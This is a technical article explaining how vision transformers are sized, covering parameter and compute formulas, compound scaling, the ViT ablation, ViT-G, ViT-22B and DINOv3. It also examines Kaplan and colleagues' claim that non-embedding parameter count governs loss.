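# Scaling vision transformers in all dimensions at once, and whether non-embedding parameter count governs performance

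## The dimensions of a vision transformer and what each one costs

A vision transformer is a neural network that cuts an image into square patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues at Google introduced it in *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). They applied the transformer, an architecture from machine translation, to images with as few changes as they could. Wang, Ren and colleagues observe in *ViT-5* (2026) that the core design has barely changed since then, and that recent systems combining vision and language, such as SigLIP-2 and Qwen3-VL, still use essentially the original to encode images.

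Researchers can enlarge a vision transformer by adding layers, widening them, adding attention heads, or using smaller patches. Some of these changes add trained weights (parameters), while smaller patches add almost none but multiply the amount of computation. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (November 2026), a study of models that take in both images and text, compares encoders of different depth and width at matched compute. Its main encoder has 27 layers and 0.4 billion parameters. A wider variant with more parameters performed similarly at answering questions about images.

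### From pixels to a class label

A vision transformer first cuts an image into squares of side p pixels, where p is the *patch size*. Training usually uses colour images 224 pixels on a side, which gives (224/p)² patches, or 14 rows of 14 (196 in total) when p = 16. The number after the slash in a model's name is its patch size, so ViT-B/16 is the "Base" model with 16-pixel patches.

Each 16 × 16-pixel patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. A trained matrix, the *patch embedding*, turns these numbers into a vector called a *token*, whose length d is the model's *width*. ViT-B's width is also 768, but this is a coincidence. In ViT-L, the same 768 numbers become a vector of length 1,024.

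Attention, the next operation, has no built-in information about where each patch was in the image, so the model adds a trained position vector to every token. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues left out the positions in a quick test, accuracy on ImageNet, a public collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, fell from about 64 to 61 percent. The choice of position encoding made hardly any difference. They also put one extra trained token, the class token, at the front of the sequence. With that token included, the sequences in *Vision Transformer Finetuning Benefits from Non-Smooth Components* (2026) are 197 tokens long for models with 16-pixel patches and 257 for those with 14-pixel patches.

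The tokens then pass through a stack of identical blocks. The number of blocks is the *depth*, ℓ. A block has two parts.

The attention part moves information between tokens. Three trained matrices turn each token into a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score. After scaling, a function called softmax converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the token's output is the weighted average of all the values. The model runs several of these operations, called *attention heads*, in parallel on shorter vectors. The length of these vectors is the *head dimension*, usually d divided by the number of heads, which gives 768/12 = 64 in ViT-B. A fourth matrix combines the heads' outputs into a vector of length d.

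The second part is a feed-forward network, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each token separately. One matrix expands the token from length d to length m, called the *MLP width*. The network then applies a simple nonlinear function, and a second matrix brings the token back to length d. Usually m = 4d. Each part adds its output to its input, so a token keeps the same length from the first block to the last.

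After the last block, the model reduces its tokens to a single vector. Dosovitskiy and colleagues kept the class token's vector and discarded the rest. Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Vision Transformers*, compared this with pooling all the patch tokens, either by averaging them or by one more attention step, and found little difference in accuracy. They dropped the class token to save memory. Google's TPU chips pad the token count up to a multiple of 128, so adding a class token to 256 patch tokens can increase memory use by up to 50%. A final linear layer, the classifier, turns the resulting vector into one score per class.

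### Counting the parameters

Nearly all the weights sit in the blocks. Attention has four matrices of size d × d, for queries, keys, values and the output, which makes 4d² weights. (The heads split these matrices among themselves and add nothing.) The MLP has a d × m matrix and an m × d matrix, which makes 2dm. A block therefore has

4d² + 2dm parameters,

or 12d² when m = 4d. A model of ℓ blocks has N ≈ 12ℓd².

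Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, use the same formula for text. Their N is the *non-embedding parameter count*, which leaves out the tables that turn words and positions into vectors, along with small items such as biases. In a vision transformer, the equivalent count leaves out the patch embedding and the position vectors.

For ViT-B the formula gives 12 × 12 × 768² = 84,934,656, or about 85 million. It does equally well on the larger models that Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained:

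| Model | Depth ℓ | Width d | MLP width m | Heads | Head dimension | 12ℓd² | Reported parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 12 | 768 | 3,072 | 12 | 64 | 85M | 86M |
| ViT-Large | 24 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16 | 64 | 302M | 307M |
| ViT-Huge | 32 | 1,280 | 5,120 | 16 | 80 | 629M | 632M |

PyTorch's *torchvision.models.vit b 32* lists 88,224,232 parameters for ViT-B/32 with a 1,000-class classifier. The blocks' matrices contain 84,934,656 of these, the patch embedding 2,359,296, the classifier 769,000 and the position vectors 38,400. The remaining 122,880 are other biases, normalisation weights and the class token.

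The short formula, 12ℓd², is inaccurate when m is not 4d. ViT-G, the largest model of Zhai and colleagues, has 48 blocks of width 1,664 and an MLP width of 8,192, almost five times d. The short formula gives 1.59 billion parameters, while the full expression gives the reported 1.84 billion.

N grows linearly with depth but with the square of width, so very different models can have the same N. A stack of 48 blocks of width 384 has as many block parameters as ViT-B's 12 blocks of width 768. The two models differ in *shape*, the way a model divides its parameters among depth, width, MLP width and heads. A common summary of shape is the *aspect ratio*, d/ℓ, which is 64 for ViT-B and 8 for the 48-block model.

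### Counting the arithmetic

Running a token through a matrix takes one multiplication and one addition per weight. A forward pass therefore takes about 2N operations per token, and 2Nn for an image of n tokens.

Attention adds a cost that involves no weights at all. Every token's query meets every token's key, which takes about 2n²d operations per block across all the heads, and averaging the values takes another 2n²d. The whole forward pass comes to about

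2Nn + 4ℓn²d operations.

*CroCo* (2022), a paper on 3D vision, works this out for ViT-B/16 with n = 196 and gets 34.7 GFLOPs (billions of floating-point operations). Including the patch embedding, normalisation and all other small steps raises the total to 35.3 GFLOPs. Kaplan and colleagues give an attention term half as large, probably because each token in their language models attends only to the tokens before it, which make up half the context on average.

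With m = 4d, the ratio of the squared term to the rest is n/(6d), or about 4 percent for ViT-B/16 and 1 percent for ViT-B/32. At ViT-B's width, the two terms would be equal at 4,608 tokens, which for a 224-pixel image means patches little more than 3 pixels wide. At ordinary sizes, compute therefore rises nearly in proportion to the number of tokens. At higher resolution, it rises noticeably faster. Going from 224 to 384 pixels gives ViT-B/16 2.94 times as many tokens, while the compute that Zhai and colleagues list rises from 35.1 to 111.3 GFLOPs, a factor of 3.17.

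Published FLOP counts follow two conventions that differ by a factor of two. Zhai and colleagues give 8.7 GFLOPs for ViT-B/32, while PyTorch gives 4.41. Wang and colleagues list 17.6 for a standard Base model with 16-pixel patches, half of the 35.1 above. The lower figures are consistent with counting a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, while the 2N rule counts them as two.

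### Same size, four times the compute

ViT-B/32 has 87 million parameters and requires 8.7 GFLOPs per image, while ViT-B/16 has 86 million and requires 35.1. Their blocks are identical in size, so they have the same non-embedding parameter count, N. Halving the side of a patch quadruples the number of patches, from 49 to 196, so the model applies every weight in the blocks four times as often. ViT-B/16 is also more accurate.

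ViT-B/32 needs less compute than ViT-B/16 but has slightly more parameters because its patch embedding is larger. The patch embedding matrix has one row for every number in a patch and one column for every entry of the token, so its size is 3p² × d. It holds 2.36 million weights with 32-pixel patches and 0.59 million with 16-pixel patches. ViT-B/16 needs more position vectors, which add about 0.11 million parameters, so overall it has 1.66 million fewer than ViT-B/32. Both models use about 0.23 GFLOPs to embed an image. The formula in *Language-Image Alignment with Fixed Text Encoders* (2025) gives 2 × n × 3p² × d operations for this step, and n × p² is the number of pixels, which is the same for both models.

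The effect of doubling each dimension follows from the formulas. These factors take ViT-B/16 as the starting point:

| What doubles | Non-embedding parameters | Forward compute per image |
|---|---|---|
| Depth ℓ | ×2 | ×2 |
| Width d, keeping m = 4d | ×4 | ×3.9 |
| MLP width m alone | ×1.7 | ×1.6 |
| Number of heads, width fixed | ×1 | ×1 |
| Patch size p | ×1 | ×0.25 |
| Side of the image in pixels | ×1 | ×4.5 |

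Doubling the number of heads at fixed width halves the head dimension, so the total compute stays almost the same. Dosovitskiy and colleagues tie the head dimension to the width for this reason. Compute still rises slightly because softmax runs once per head. *Language-Image Alignment with Fixed Text Encoders* puts softmax at 3n² operations per head, which comes to about 0.02 of the 35 GFLOPs for all of ViT-B/16, so doubling the heads would barely change the total operation count.

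### Training compute and power laws

Training takes more computation than running the model, because after each forward pass a backward pass computes how to adjust the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so the two together take roughly 6N operations per token. *Training compute*, C, is therefore about 6N times the number of tokens processed.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained ViT-B/16 for seven passes over 303 million images, each of 196 patches. The 6N rule estimates 212 exaFLOPs for this run (an exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ operations). Tripling the full forward compute of 35.1 GFLOPs per image gives 223, and they report 224. For ViT-B/32 they report 55, so an experiment that matches models by parameters and ignores patch size can compare models whose training compute differs fourfold.

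Studies of scale usually summarise their results as *power laws*, such as E = aC^(−b), where E is the error and C is compute. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by the same factor. On logarithmic axes the law is a straight line with slope −b, because log E = log a − b log C. The *scaling exponent* b is often small. Kaplan and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.076 for the loss of language models against N, so doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95. Halving the loss would take roughly nine thousand times the parameters, if the law held that far.

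Zhai and colleagues trained vision transformers of many sizes for many durations and recorded the lowest error E reached at each level of compute C. The models that reach it are called *compute-optimal*. Over more than two orders of magnitude of compute, their errors stay close to a power law, which is a straight line on log-log axes, but they depart from it at both ends. At the high end, the error approaches a floor that no amount of compute seems to remove, so the fit needs a constant: E = aC^(−b) + c. When E is a loss, the part above the floor is called the *reducible loss*. At the low end, very small models do better than the power law predicts, since even a model that always guesses the most common class is sometimes right.

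### Pretraining, few-shot tests and JFT

Researchers normally *pretrain* a vision transformer on a very large image set, then *transfer* it to another task. The error in these plots is usually the error on that second task. One way to transfer a model is fine-tuning, which replaces the classifier and continues training the whole network on the new images. This gives the best accuracy but is slow to repeat for hundreds of models.

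*Few-shot linear evaluation* is a substitute for fine-tuning that takes less compute. The researcher freezes the model, takes a few labelled images per class (typically five or ten), and fits a linear classifier to the vectors the model produces for them. Dosovitskiy and colleagues fit the classifier by regularised least squares, which has an exact solution. With ten images per class, the test uses less than 1 percent of ImageNet's labels.

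Few-shot accuracy does not always change in step with other measures. Zhai and colleagues found that their small Ti/16 model needed training on nearly 100 times as many images as L/16 to match it in a ten-shot test, but only about 20 times as many to match it after fine-tuning. They also found that a strong penalty on large weights in the classifier improved few-shot accuracy but made the model worse at its pretraining task. Ranking model shapes by few-shot accuracy may therefore give a different order than ranking them by pretraining loss.

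Much of the evidence also depends on image sets that only Google has, so outsiders cannot rerun those experiments exactly. *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2017) describes one of these sets, JFT-300M, which has 300 million images with 375 million labels in 18,291 categories. An algorithm assigned the labels from web signals and user feedback, and about 20 percent of them are wrong. Zhai and colleagues used a successor, JFT-3B, with nearly three billion images and around 30,000 labels. They repeated part of their study on ImageNet-21k, a public set of about 14 million images, and found that the same form of power law fitted the results.

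For images, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, and later Zhai and colleagues, recommend *joint scaling*, which means making the model deeper and wider and its patches smaller all at once, by similar factors. For text, Kaplan and colleagues claim that the shape of the model has very little effect on its loss once the non-embedding parameter count is fixed.

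## Enlarging every dimension together, from the first ablation to ViT-G

The advice to enlarge every dimension together predates the vision transformer. It comes from work on convolutional networks, which dominated computer vision until about 2020. A convolutional network slides small trained filters over an image, so each early output depends on only a small neighbourhood of pixels. Engineers can enlarge such a network by adding layers, adding channels (the values it computes at each position, whose number is the network's width) or giving it larger images. Tan and Le (2019) noted in *EfficientNet* that most earlier work had enlarged only one of the three, and they looked for a rule for enlarging all three together.

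### Compound scaling of convolutional networks

Their rule, *compound scaling*, has a single setting, φ, which stands for the amount of extra compute available. It multiplies the depth by α^φ, the number of channels by β^φ and the side of the image by γ^φ. The three constants must satisfy

α · β² · γ² ≈ 2, with α, β and γ all at least 1.

The width and resolution terms are squared because doubling the channels or the side of the image quadruples the compute of a convolutional network, while doubling the number of layers only doubles it. Raising φ by one therefore roughly doubles the network's total compute.

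Tan and Le found the constants by a small grid search around a small network, EfficientNet-B0. The best values were α = 1.2, β = 1.1 and γ = 1.15. They then kept these values and raised φ to produce the larger networks B1 to B7. They acknowledged that a search around a large network might find better constants, but it would have taken far too much compute.

These constants are nearly equal. If all three dimensions grew by the same factor, the constraint would set that factor at 2^(1/5), or about 1.149. The differences compound, though, so after six doublings of compute the rule makes a network 3.0 times as deep but only 1.8 times as wide.

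To test the rule, Tan and Le enlarged four networks to roughly four times their original compute, either in one dimension or in all three. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet in percent:

| Network | Depth alone | Width alone | Resolution alone | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 79.0 | 78.9 | 79.1 | 81.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 78.1 | 77.7 | 77.5 | 78.8 |
| MobileNetV2 | 76.8 | 76.4 | 74.8 | 77.4 |
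| MobileNetV1 | – | 74.2 | 72.7 | 75.6 |

Compound scaling beat the best single dimension every time, by 2.0 points for EfficientNet-B0, the network used to fit the constants, but by only 0.6 or 0.7 points for ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2. The largest network, B7, reached 84.3% with 66 million parameters, equalling the best earlier result, which took 557 million. Tan and Le attribute that gain to the scaling rule, a better baseline network and better training settings.

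They explain the rule by saying that the dimensions depend on one another. A larger image spreads an object over more pixels, so the network needs more layers before its filters can cover the whole object, and more channels to capture the finer detail. They also found that widening a shallow network on small images soon stopped helping, while widening a deeper network on larger images helped for longer.

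Part of this explanation fails for vision transformers. Their attention connects every patch to every other patch in the first block, so a finer grid of patches does not need extra layers to link distant parts of the image. Any case for joint scaling in transformers therefore needs its own evidence.

### The ablation in the original paper

In an appendix to their paper, Dosovitskiy and colleagues report an *ablation*, an experiment that changes one part of a model at a time. They started with a model that had 8 blocks, a width of 1,024, an MLP width of 2,048 and 32-pixel patches. They varied its dimensions separately and then all together, and compared the results by five-shot linear accuracy on ImageNet.

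Increasing depth improved results the most, with clear gains up to 64 layers, although returns diminished after 16. Increasing width made the least difference. Smaller patches gave steady gains without adding parameters, and enlarging all dimensions in proportion also gave what the paper calls "robust improvements".

Dosovitskiy and colleagues also concluded that "scaling should emphasize depth over width if any" and that compute might predict performance better than the number of parameters does. Two models in their main experiments fit the second suggestion. ViT-L/32 has about 3.5 times as many parameters as ViT-B/16, but its larger patches bring its training compute down to a similar level, 196 exaFLOPs against 224. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, the two models reached 84.4% and 84.2% accuracy.

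"An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words" takes the shapes of its Base and Large models from BERT, a language model, and adds a Huge model of its own. None of the three shapes comes from the ablation. Large is twice as deep as Base but only a third wider.

### From diminishing returns to a scaling rule

The usual argument for joint scaling is that enlarging any one dimension alone brings diminishing returns, so a larger budget should be spread across all of them. This is a good reason not to spend the whole budget on one dimension, but it does not show that the dimensions should grow by equal factors.

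A simple model makes the gap visible. Suppose that depth and width each reduce their own part of the error, so that the reducible error is

Aℓ^(−u) + Bd^(−v),

where A, B, u and v are positive constants, and suppose that compute is proportional to ℓd². Both dimensions then have diminishing returns. The best split is the one where the last unit of compute gains as much from depth as from width. This happens when 2uAℓ^(−u) = vBd^(−v), which makes the best depth proportional to d^(v/u). Equal growth is right only if u = v. If v were twice u, a model of twice the width should have four times the depth. Researchers therefore have to measure the exponents, as later studies did when they fitted shapes to a compute budget.

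The ablation could not answer the question either, partly because its models used different amounts of compute. Going from 8 layers to 64 multiplies compute by eight. Doubling the width of the starting model multiplies it by about three if the MLP width stays at 2,048, and by four if the MLP width doubles too. Doubling the depth and both widths while halving the patch size multiplies it by 32. In general, scaling every dimension by a factor s multiplies compute by about s⁵, because depth contributes s, the two widths together contribute s² and the number of patches contributes s². The EfficientNet constraint follows the same arithmetic.

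A fair comparison for the 64-layer model would therefore be a model with every dimension enlarged by a factor of 8^(1/5), or about 1.5, giving it 12 layers, a width of about 1,550 and 21-pixel patches. Without that comparison, the robust gains from joint scaling may partly reflect how quickly its compute rises. Matching for compute would probably not make width look any better, since width helped least even though doubling it takes more compute than doubling depth.

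The starting model may have favoured depth. It had 8 blocks of width 1,024, giving an aspect ratio of 128, twice that of ViT-B, so it was unusually shallow for its width. Returns from depth began to diminish after 16 layers, where the aspect ratio is 64, the same as ViT-B's. A narrower, deeper starting model might have gained more from width. The starting model's MLP was also only twice as wide as the tokens, instead of the usual four times.

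Finally, the ablation is weak support for growing every dimension equally. It used one small model and one measure of accuracy, and the most specific advice drawn from it was to favour depth over width.

### How ViT-g and ViT-G got their shapes

Zhai and colleagues turned the ablation into a firmer rule, citing it for the conclusion that the most effective approach is to scale depth, width, MLP width and patch size simultaneously and by a similar amount. The original claim was only that proportional scaling gave robust improvements. The restated rule also leaves out the preference for depth and does not list attention heads. They followed this rule when they designed their two largest models, ViT-g and ViT-G, but did not test it again.

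In their own search for shapes, they considered memory and speed but ignored accuracy. They wanted the whole model to fit on a single core of a TPUv3 chip, but could not easily predict which shapes would fit, because the compiler that translates a model into instructions for the chip makes complicated trade-offs between speed and memory. They therefore created many vision transformers with different depths, widths, MLP widths and numbers of heads, trained each for a few steps, and recorded whether it fitted and how fast it ran. They kept the patch size at 14 pixels.

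Memory was tight because training stores more than the weights. The weights of a model with about two billion parameters take up 8 GiB, and Adam, the usual training algorithm, stores two extra numbers per parameter, which adds 16 GiB. Zhai and colleagues switched to a modified version of Adafactor, which adds only about 4 GiB. They then chose shapes for ViT-g and ViT-G at the limit of what fitted in memory. Thin models up to 100 blocks deep also fitted, so memory alone does not explain why ViT-G has 48 blocks.

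The resulting growth was far from equal. The table compares ViT-B/16 with ViT-G/14. Its last column gives the approximate shape that ViT-G would have had if every dimension had grown by the same factor, 1.94, for the same compute per image:

| Dimension | ViT-B/16 | ViT-G/14 | Actual factor | With equal factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 12 | 48 | 4.0 | 23 |
| Width | 768 | 1,664 | 2.2 | 1,490 |
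| MLP width | 3,072 | 8,192 | 2.7 | 5,960 |
| Heads | 12 | 16 | 1.3 | 23 |
| Patch size in pixels | 16 | 14 | 1.1 (smaller) | 8 |

ViT-G has about 21 times as many parameters as ViT-B/16 and needs 27.5 times as much compute per image. Depth grew most, while the patches barely shrank. Even with the patch size fixed at 14 pixels, equal growth in the other dimensions would have produced about 33 blocks of width 2,120. The real ViT-G is deeper and narrower, with a ratio of width to depth of 35, against 64 for ViT-B. Its shape is closer to the depth-first scaling that the ablation supported than to the equal growth that Zhai and colleagues set out to follow. The number of heads grew less than the width, so each head's vector has length 104 instead of 64.

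### Error against compute

With these shapes fixed, Zhai and colleagues measured how error falls as compute rises. Their models range from 5 million to nearly 2 billion parameters, and their training sets from 1 million to 3 billion images. The shortest runs took less than one TPUv3 core-day (one core running for a day) and the longest more than 10,000.

Measuring a model at several training lengths normally requires a separate run for each length, because the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, has to fall towards zero by a planned end. "Scaling Vision Transformers" instead covers many lengths with one long run, in which the learning rate falls slowly, in proportion to one over the square root of the number of steps. At each length to be measured, a short final phase branches off and lowers the learning rate to zero.

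To the lowest error reached at each level of compute, they fitted the curve

E = a(C + d)^(−b) + c.

E is the error rate on ImageNet, after either fine-tuning or ten-shot linear evaluation, and C is the training compute in core-days. The four constants come from the fit:

- a sets the height of the curve.
- b is the scaling exponent, which sets how fast the reducible part of the error falls.
- c is the error that would remain with unlimited compute. Zhai and colleagues take it as a sign of a ceiling on ImageNet accuracy.
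- d shifts the curve sideways. (It is a fitted constant here, not the model's width.) Without it, the formula would give an infinite error at zero compute. With it, the error at zero compute is a finite ad^(−b) + c.

Zhai and colleagues call this a double-saturating power law because the curve flattens at both ends. Some results on a set of pet photographs did not fit the curve, and Zhai and colleagues suggest that their models may not have been ideal or that the law may not be universal.

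The study concludes that compute, model size and data should all grow together. This is a different claim from the rule about dimensions, because it concerns the model's total size, not how to divide that size among depth, width and patches. The study has good evidence for it. With 30 million training images, L/16 reached a ten-shot accuracy of 72.2% after 400,000 steps, then fell to 67.2% after 4 million. With 3 billion images, it reached 81.5%. The tiny Ti/16 hardly benefited from the extra data, reaching 51.6% with 30 million images and 52.1% with 3 billion.

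Other experiments also show that a larger model needs enough data. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues pretrained on ImageNet alone, ViT-L/16 scored 76.5% and the smaller ViT-B/16 scored 77.9%. After pretraining on JFT-300M, ViT-L/16 was three points ahead. In *Scaling Remote Sensing Foundation Models* (2025), Wickrema, Mace and colleagues found almost no gain from enlarging vision transformers for satellite images from 86 million to 1.8 billion parameters. More images did reduce the loss, and they concluded that data was the limit, even with a collection of more than a quadrillion pixels.

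When data is plentiful, large models learn more from each image. Ti/16 needed nearly 100 times as many images as L/16 in ten-shot evaluation, and about 20 times as many after fine-tuning. Zhai and colleagues therefore recommended training a larger model for fewer steps. Kaplan and colleagues had given similar advice for language models.

None of this tests whether other shapes would work better for the larger models. The curve joins the best results from a single family of models, in which nearly every size has only one combination of depth and width. A family with better shapes could have a lower curve.

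The smallest models include one exception, which Zhai and colleagues do not discuss. Their s/16 model has 6 blocks of width 256 and 5.0 million parameters, while Ti/16 has 12 blocks of width 192 and 5.5 million. After 2 million steps on 300 million images, s/16 had a ten-shot accuracy of 48.1% on ImageNet and Ti/16 had 51.6%. The deeper model was also more accurate on three other image sets. Ti/16 needs about 14% more compute per image, but this probably explains little of the gap, because s/16 gained only 0.8 points when its training went from 1.2 million to 2 million steps. The deeper model had no clear advantage early in training, and at 20,000 steps the two were level. The models also differ in their number of attention heads, with eight in s/16 and three in Ti/16, so the gap may not be due to depth and width alone. Still, the result agrees with the ablation, which favored depth, and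 it suggests that models of nearly the same size can differ by several points because of their shape.

ViT-G reached 90.45% accuracy on ImageNet after fine-tuning, the best result when it was published in 2021. The previous record for a vision transformer was 88.55%, set by ViT-H/14. ViT-G reached 84.86% with ten labelled images per class and 69.52% with one.

The new shape alone does not explain these figures. Zhai and colleagues also changed the training recipe and used a larger image set, and the larger set alone improved ImageNet results by about one point for both small and large models. Accuracy was already close to levelling off at the largest sizes. Going from ViT-g to ViT-G nearly doubled the parameters and raised training compute by about 40%, but ten-shot accuracy rose only from 84.5% to 84.9%.

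### ViT-22B, DINOv3 and the models of 2026

Designers of later large models mostly stopped adding layers and made their models much wider. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) introduced Google's ViT-22B, which has nearly twelve times as many parameters as ViT-G but the same 48 blocks. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's model of the same name, which likewise has the same depth as its predecessor, DINOv2.

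| Model | Depth | Width | MLP width | Heads | Patch size | Parameters | Aspect ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-G | 48 | 1,664 | 8,192 | 16 | 14 | 1.8B | 35 |
| ViT-e | 56 | 1,792 | 15,360 | 16 | 14 | 3.9B | 32 |
| ViT-22B | 48 | 6,144 | 24,576 | 48 | 14 | 21.7B | 128 |
| DINOv2 giant | 40 | 1,536 | 4,096 | 24 | 14 | 1.1B | 38 |
| DINOv3 7B | 40 | 4,096 | 8,192 | 32 | 16 | 6.7B | 102 |

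Google built ViT-e between ViT-G and ViT-22B, and most of its extra parameters went into the MLP, which is more than eight times as wide as the tokens. ViT-22B returned to an MLP four times as wide as the tokens, and its tokens are 3.7 times as wide as ViT-G's. ViT-22B has an aspect ratio of 128, the same as the small model that gained most from extra depth in the original ablation.

Djolonga and colleagues explain most of their changes to the architecture, but they do not say why they gave ViT-22B 48 blocks. One plausible reason is speed, because several chips can each work on a slice of a wide matrix at the same time, while the blocks of a deep model have to run one after another. They divided ViT-22B's matrices among chips and also ran the attention and MLP parts of each block in parallel. Training used 54.9% of the chips' theoretical arithmetic capacity, against 44.0% for ViT-e, whose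 matrices they had not divided.

At about 8 billion parameters, attention scores grew beyond 50,000, each token put nearly all its weight on a single other token, and training broke down. Djolonga and colleagues prevented this by normalising the queries and keys before taking their dot product. Size may not have been the only cause, since *Deeper Inside Deep ViT* (2025) reports unstable training in versions of the ViT-22B design with at most 86 million parameters. It also says that the design still lacks an in-depth analysis.

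It is unclear from ViT-22B's accuracy whether its wide shape was a good choice. With a linear classifier on frozen features, ViT-G reached 88.98% on ImageNet, ViT-e 89.26% and ViT-22B 89.51%. The gaps were larger on ObjectNet, a harder test with everyday objects in unusual positions, where the linear classifiers scored 69.55%, 71.54% and 74.30%. After fine-tuning at high resolution, ViT-e was slightly ahead of ViT-22B on ImageNet, at 90.70% against 90.62%. The linear-classifier gains could come from the extra parameters alone. Judging the shape would require training a deeper, narrower model with 22 billion parameters, which would be very expensive.

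DINOv3 learns from images without labels, so its results are not directly comparable with those of the Google models. Siméoni and colleagues kept DINOv2's 40 blocks and increased the width d by a factor of 2.7, the MLP width m by a factor of 2 and the number of heads by a third. (The MLP in both DINO models has three matrices instead of two, so a block has 4d² + 3dm parameters, and DINOv3's 40 blocks give the reported 6.7 billion.) They also enlarged the patches from 14 pixels to 16, although joint scaling recommends making them smaller. They enlarged the training images from 224 pixels to 256, so the model still receives 256 patches per image. They compare these dimensions with DINOv2's but give no results for other shapes of the same size.

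Their results show how much a ranking of models can depend on the test. During long training runs of both the older 1.1-billion-parameter design and the 7-billion-parameter model, ImageNet classification accuracy kept rising, but accuracy at segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel, began to fall after about 200,000 steps. In the larger model, segmentation accuracy dropped below its early level. Siméoni and colleagues solved the problem with an extra training objective that keeps the similarities between patches close to those in an earlier version of the model. An ablation that measured only ImageNet classification, as the original did, would not have revealed the decline.

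Recent studies of vision encoders use models no larger than these. *Your Transformer Is Secretly Elastic* (2026) covers 18 encoders with 22 million to 7 billion parameters, and the largest vision model in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) is DINOv3's 7-billion-parameter model. Both studies' vision models are much smaller than ViT-22B, which dates from 2023. Companies may have trained larger encoders without publishing their dimensions.

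The best-justified shape in this recent work is that of a much smaller model. Besides the wider variant mentioned earlier, *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* compares its default 0.4-billion-parameter encoder with one of half the depth and one with fewer but wider layers. The last has about as many parameters as the default, so that comparison tests shape separately from size. The paper also enlarges depth and width together, from 0.05 to 0.92 billion parameters, and finds that performance on text does not follow encoder size. When attached to a larger model of 6.4 billion parameters, the 0.4-billion-parameter encoder performs about as well as one with 1.7 billion at every compute budget tested.

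## The argument that non-embedding parameter count governs loss

Most of the evidence for joint scaling comes from models whose size and shape changed together. Kaplan and colleagues held the size of their language models fixed and changed only the shape. They found that loss depended strongly on the non-embedding parameter count, N, and only weakly on shape.

### Changing the shape at fixed size

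A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that did come next. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in ten would have a loss of 2.3 nats.

Kaplan and colleagues trained their models on WebText2, a collection of 20.3 million web documents that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. It contains about 23 billion tokens. The models ranged from 768 non-embedding parameters, the number in a single block of width 8, to 1.5 billion. A standard run lasted 250,000 steps and processed 131 billion tokens, so the model went through the collection about six times.

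In the shape tests, they changed one variable at a time and adjusted the width where necessary to keep N the same:

- **Heads.** Changing their number leaves N as it was, so the width can stay the same.
- **Depth.** A model with a quarter of the blocks needs twice the width.
- **MLP width.** If the MLP is eight times as wide as the tokens instead of four, a block has 20d² weights instead of 12d². The width d then has to fall by about 23%.

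Small differences in N remained. To correct for them, Kaplan and colleagues compared each loss with the value that a fitted curve gave for that model's N. The curve is

L(N) = (N_c/N)^0.076, with N_c ≈ 8.8 × 10¹³.

The formula describes models trained nearly to convergence on plentiful data. The constant N_c sets the height of the curve and depends on how the text is divided into tokens, so its value has no fundamental meaning. For 1.5 billion parameters, the formula gives a loss of 2.30 nats.

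The loss varied by only a few percent across a wide range of shapes. A model with 6 blocks of width 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of a model with 48 blocks of width 1,600. The second shape is that of the largest GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Varying the aspect ratio by a factor of 40 changed the loss only slightly.

The table compares these two models with the deepest one that Kaplan and colleagues mention. The figures follow from their formulas. The last column gives the ratio of attention operations that don't involve weights to the 2N operations that do, per token.

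| Blocks | Width | Aspect ratio | N | Embedding parameters | Extra attention arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4,288 | 715 | 1.32B | 220M | 2% |
| 48 | 1,600 | 33 | 1.47B | 82M | 5% |
| 207 | 768 | 3.7 | 1.47B | 39M | 11% |

The 6-block model has about 10% fewer parameters than the 48-block model, which on the fitted curve would raise its loss by 0.8%. If the 3% difference in loss has not already been corrected for size, shape accounts for only a little over 2%.

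A 3% difference at this size is about 0.07 nats. Kaplan and colleagues give two figures for the variation between repeated runs, 0.02 and 0.05 nats, and advise averaging several runs before trusting differences below 0.05. Their experiments can therefore show that very different shapes perform similarly, but cannot reliably rank shapes whose losses differ by only about 1%.

### How leaving out the embeddings changed the curves

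Kaplan and colleagues found that models of different depths followed a single trend when they plotted loss against the non-embedding parameter count, N. Only models with fewer than two layers, or with extreme ratios of depth to width, clearly departed from it. When they plotted loss against the total number of parameters instead, models of different depths followed separate curves, so the number of layers appeared to matter a great deal.

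Arithmetic partly explains the merging. The vocabulary has 50,257 entries and a passage has 1,024 positions, each with its own vector of length d, so the embeddings contain 51,281d parameters. The blocks contain 12ℓd², which makes the ratio of embedding parameters to block parameters about 4,270/(ℓd).

In a model with 2 blocks of width 128, the embeddings outnumber the block weights by about 17 to 1. A 6-block model with the same number of block weights has a width of about 74 and a ratio of about 10 to 1. Counting the embeddings therefore adds more parameters to the shallower model, so if the two have the same loss, the shallower one appears to need more parameters to reach it. In the 48-block model of width 1,600, the embeddings add less than 6% to the parameter count, so this effect almost disappears in large models.

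Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a model could have a smaller embedding matrix without losing performance. Other researchers dispute leaving embeddings out of the parameter count. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024), for example, recommends counting every parameter.

### What a 3% difference in loss is worth

Because the exponent in L(N) is so small, a small change in loss corresponds to a large change in size. If two models lie on the fitted curve and the smaller has a loss 3% higher, their sizes satisfy

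(N₂/N₁)^0.076 = 1.03, so N₂/N₁ = 1.03^(1/0.076) ≈ 1.48.

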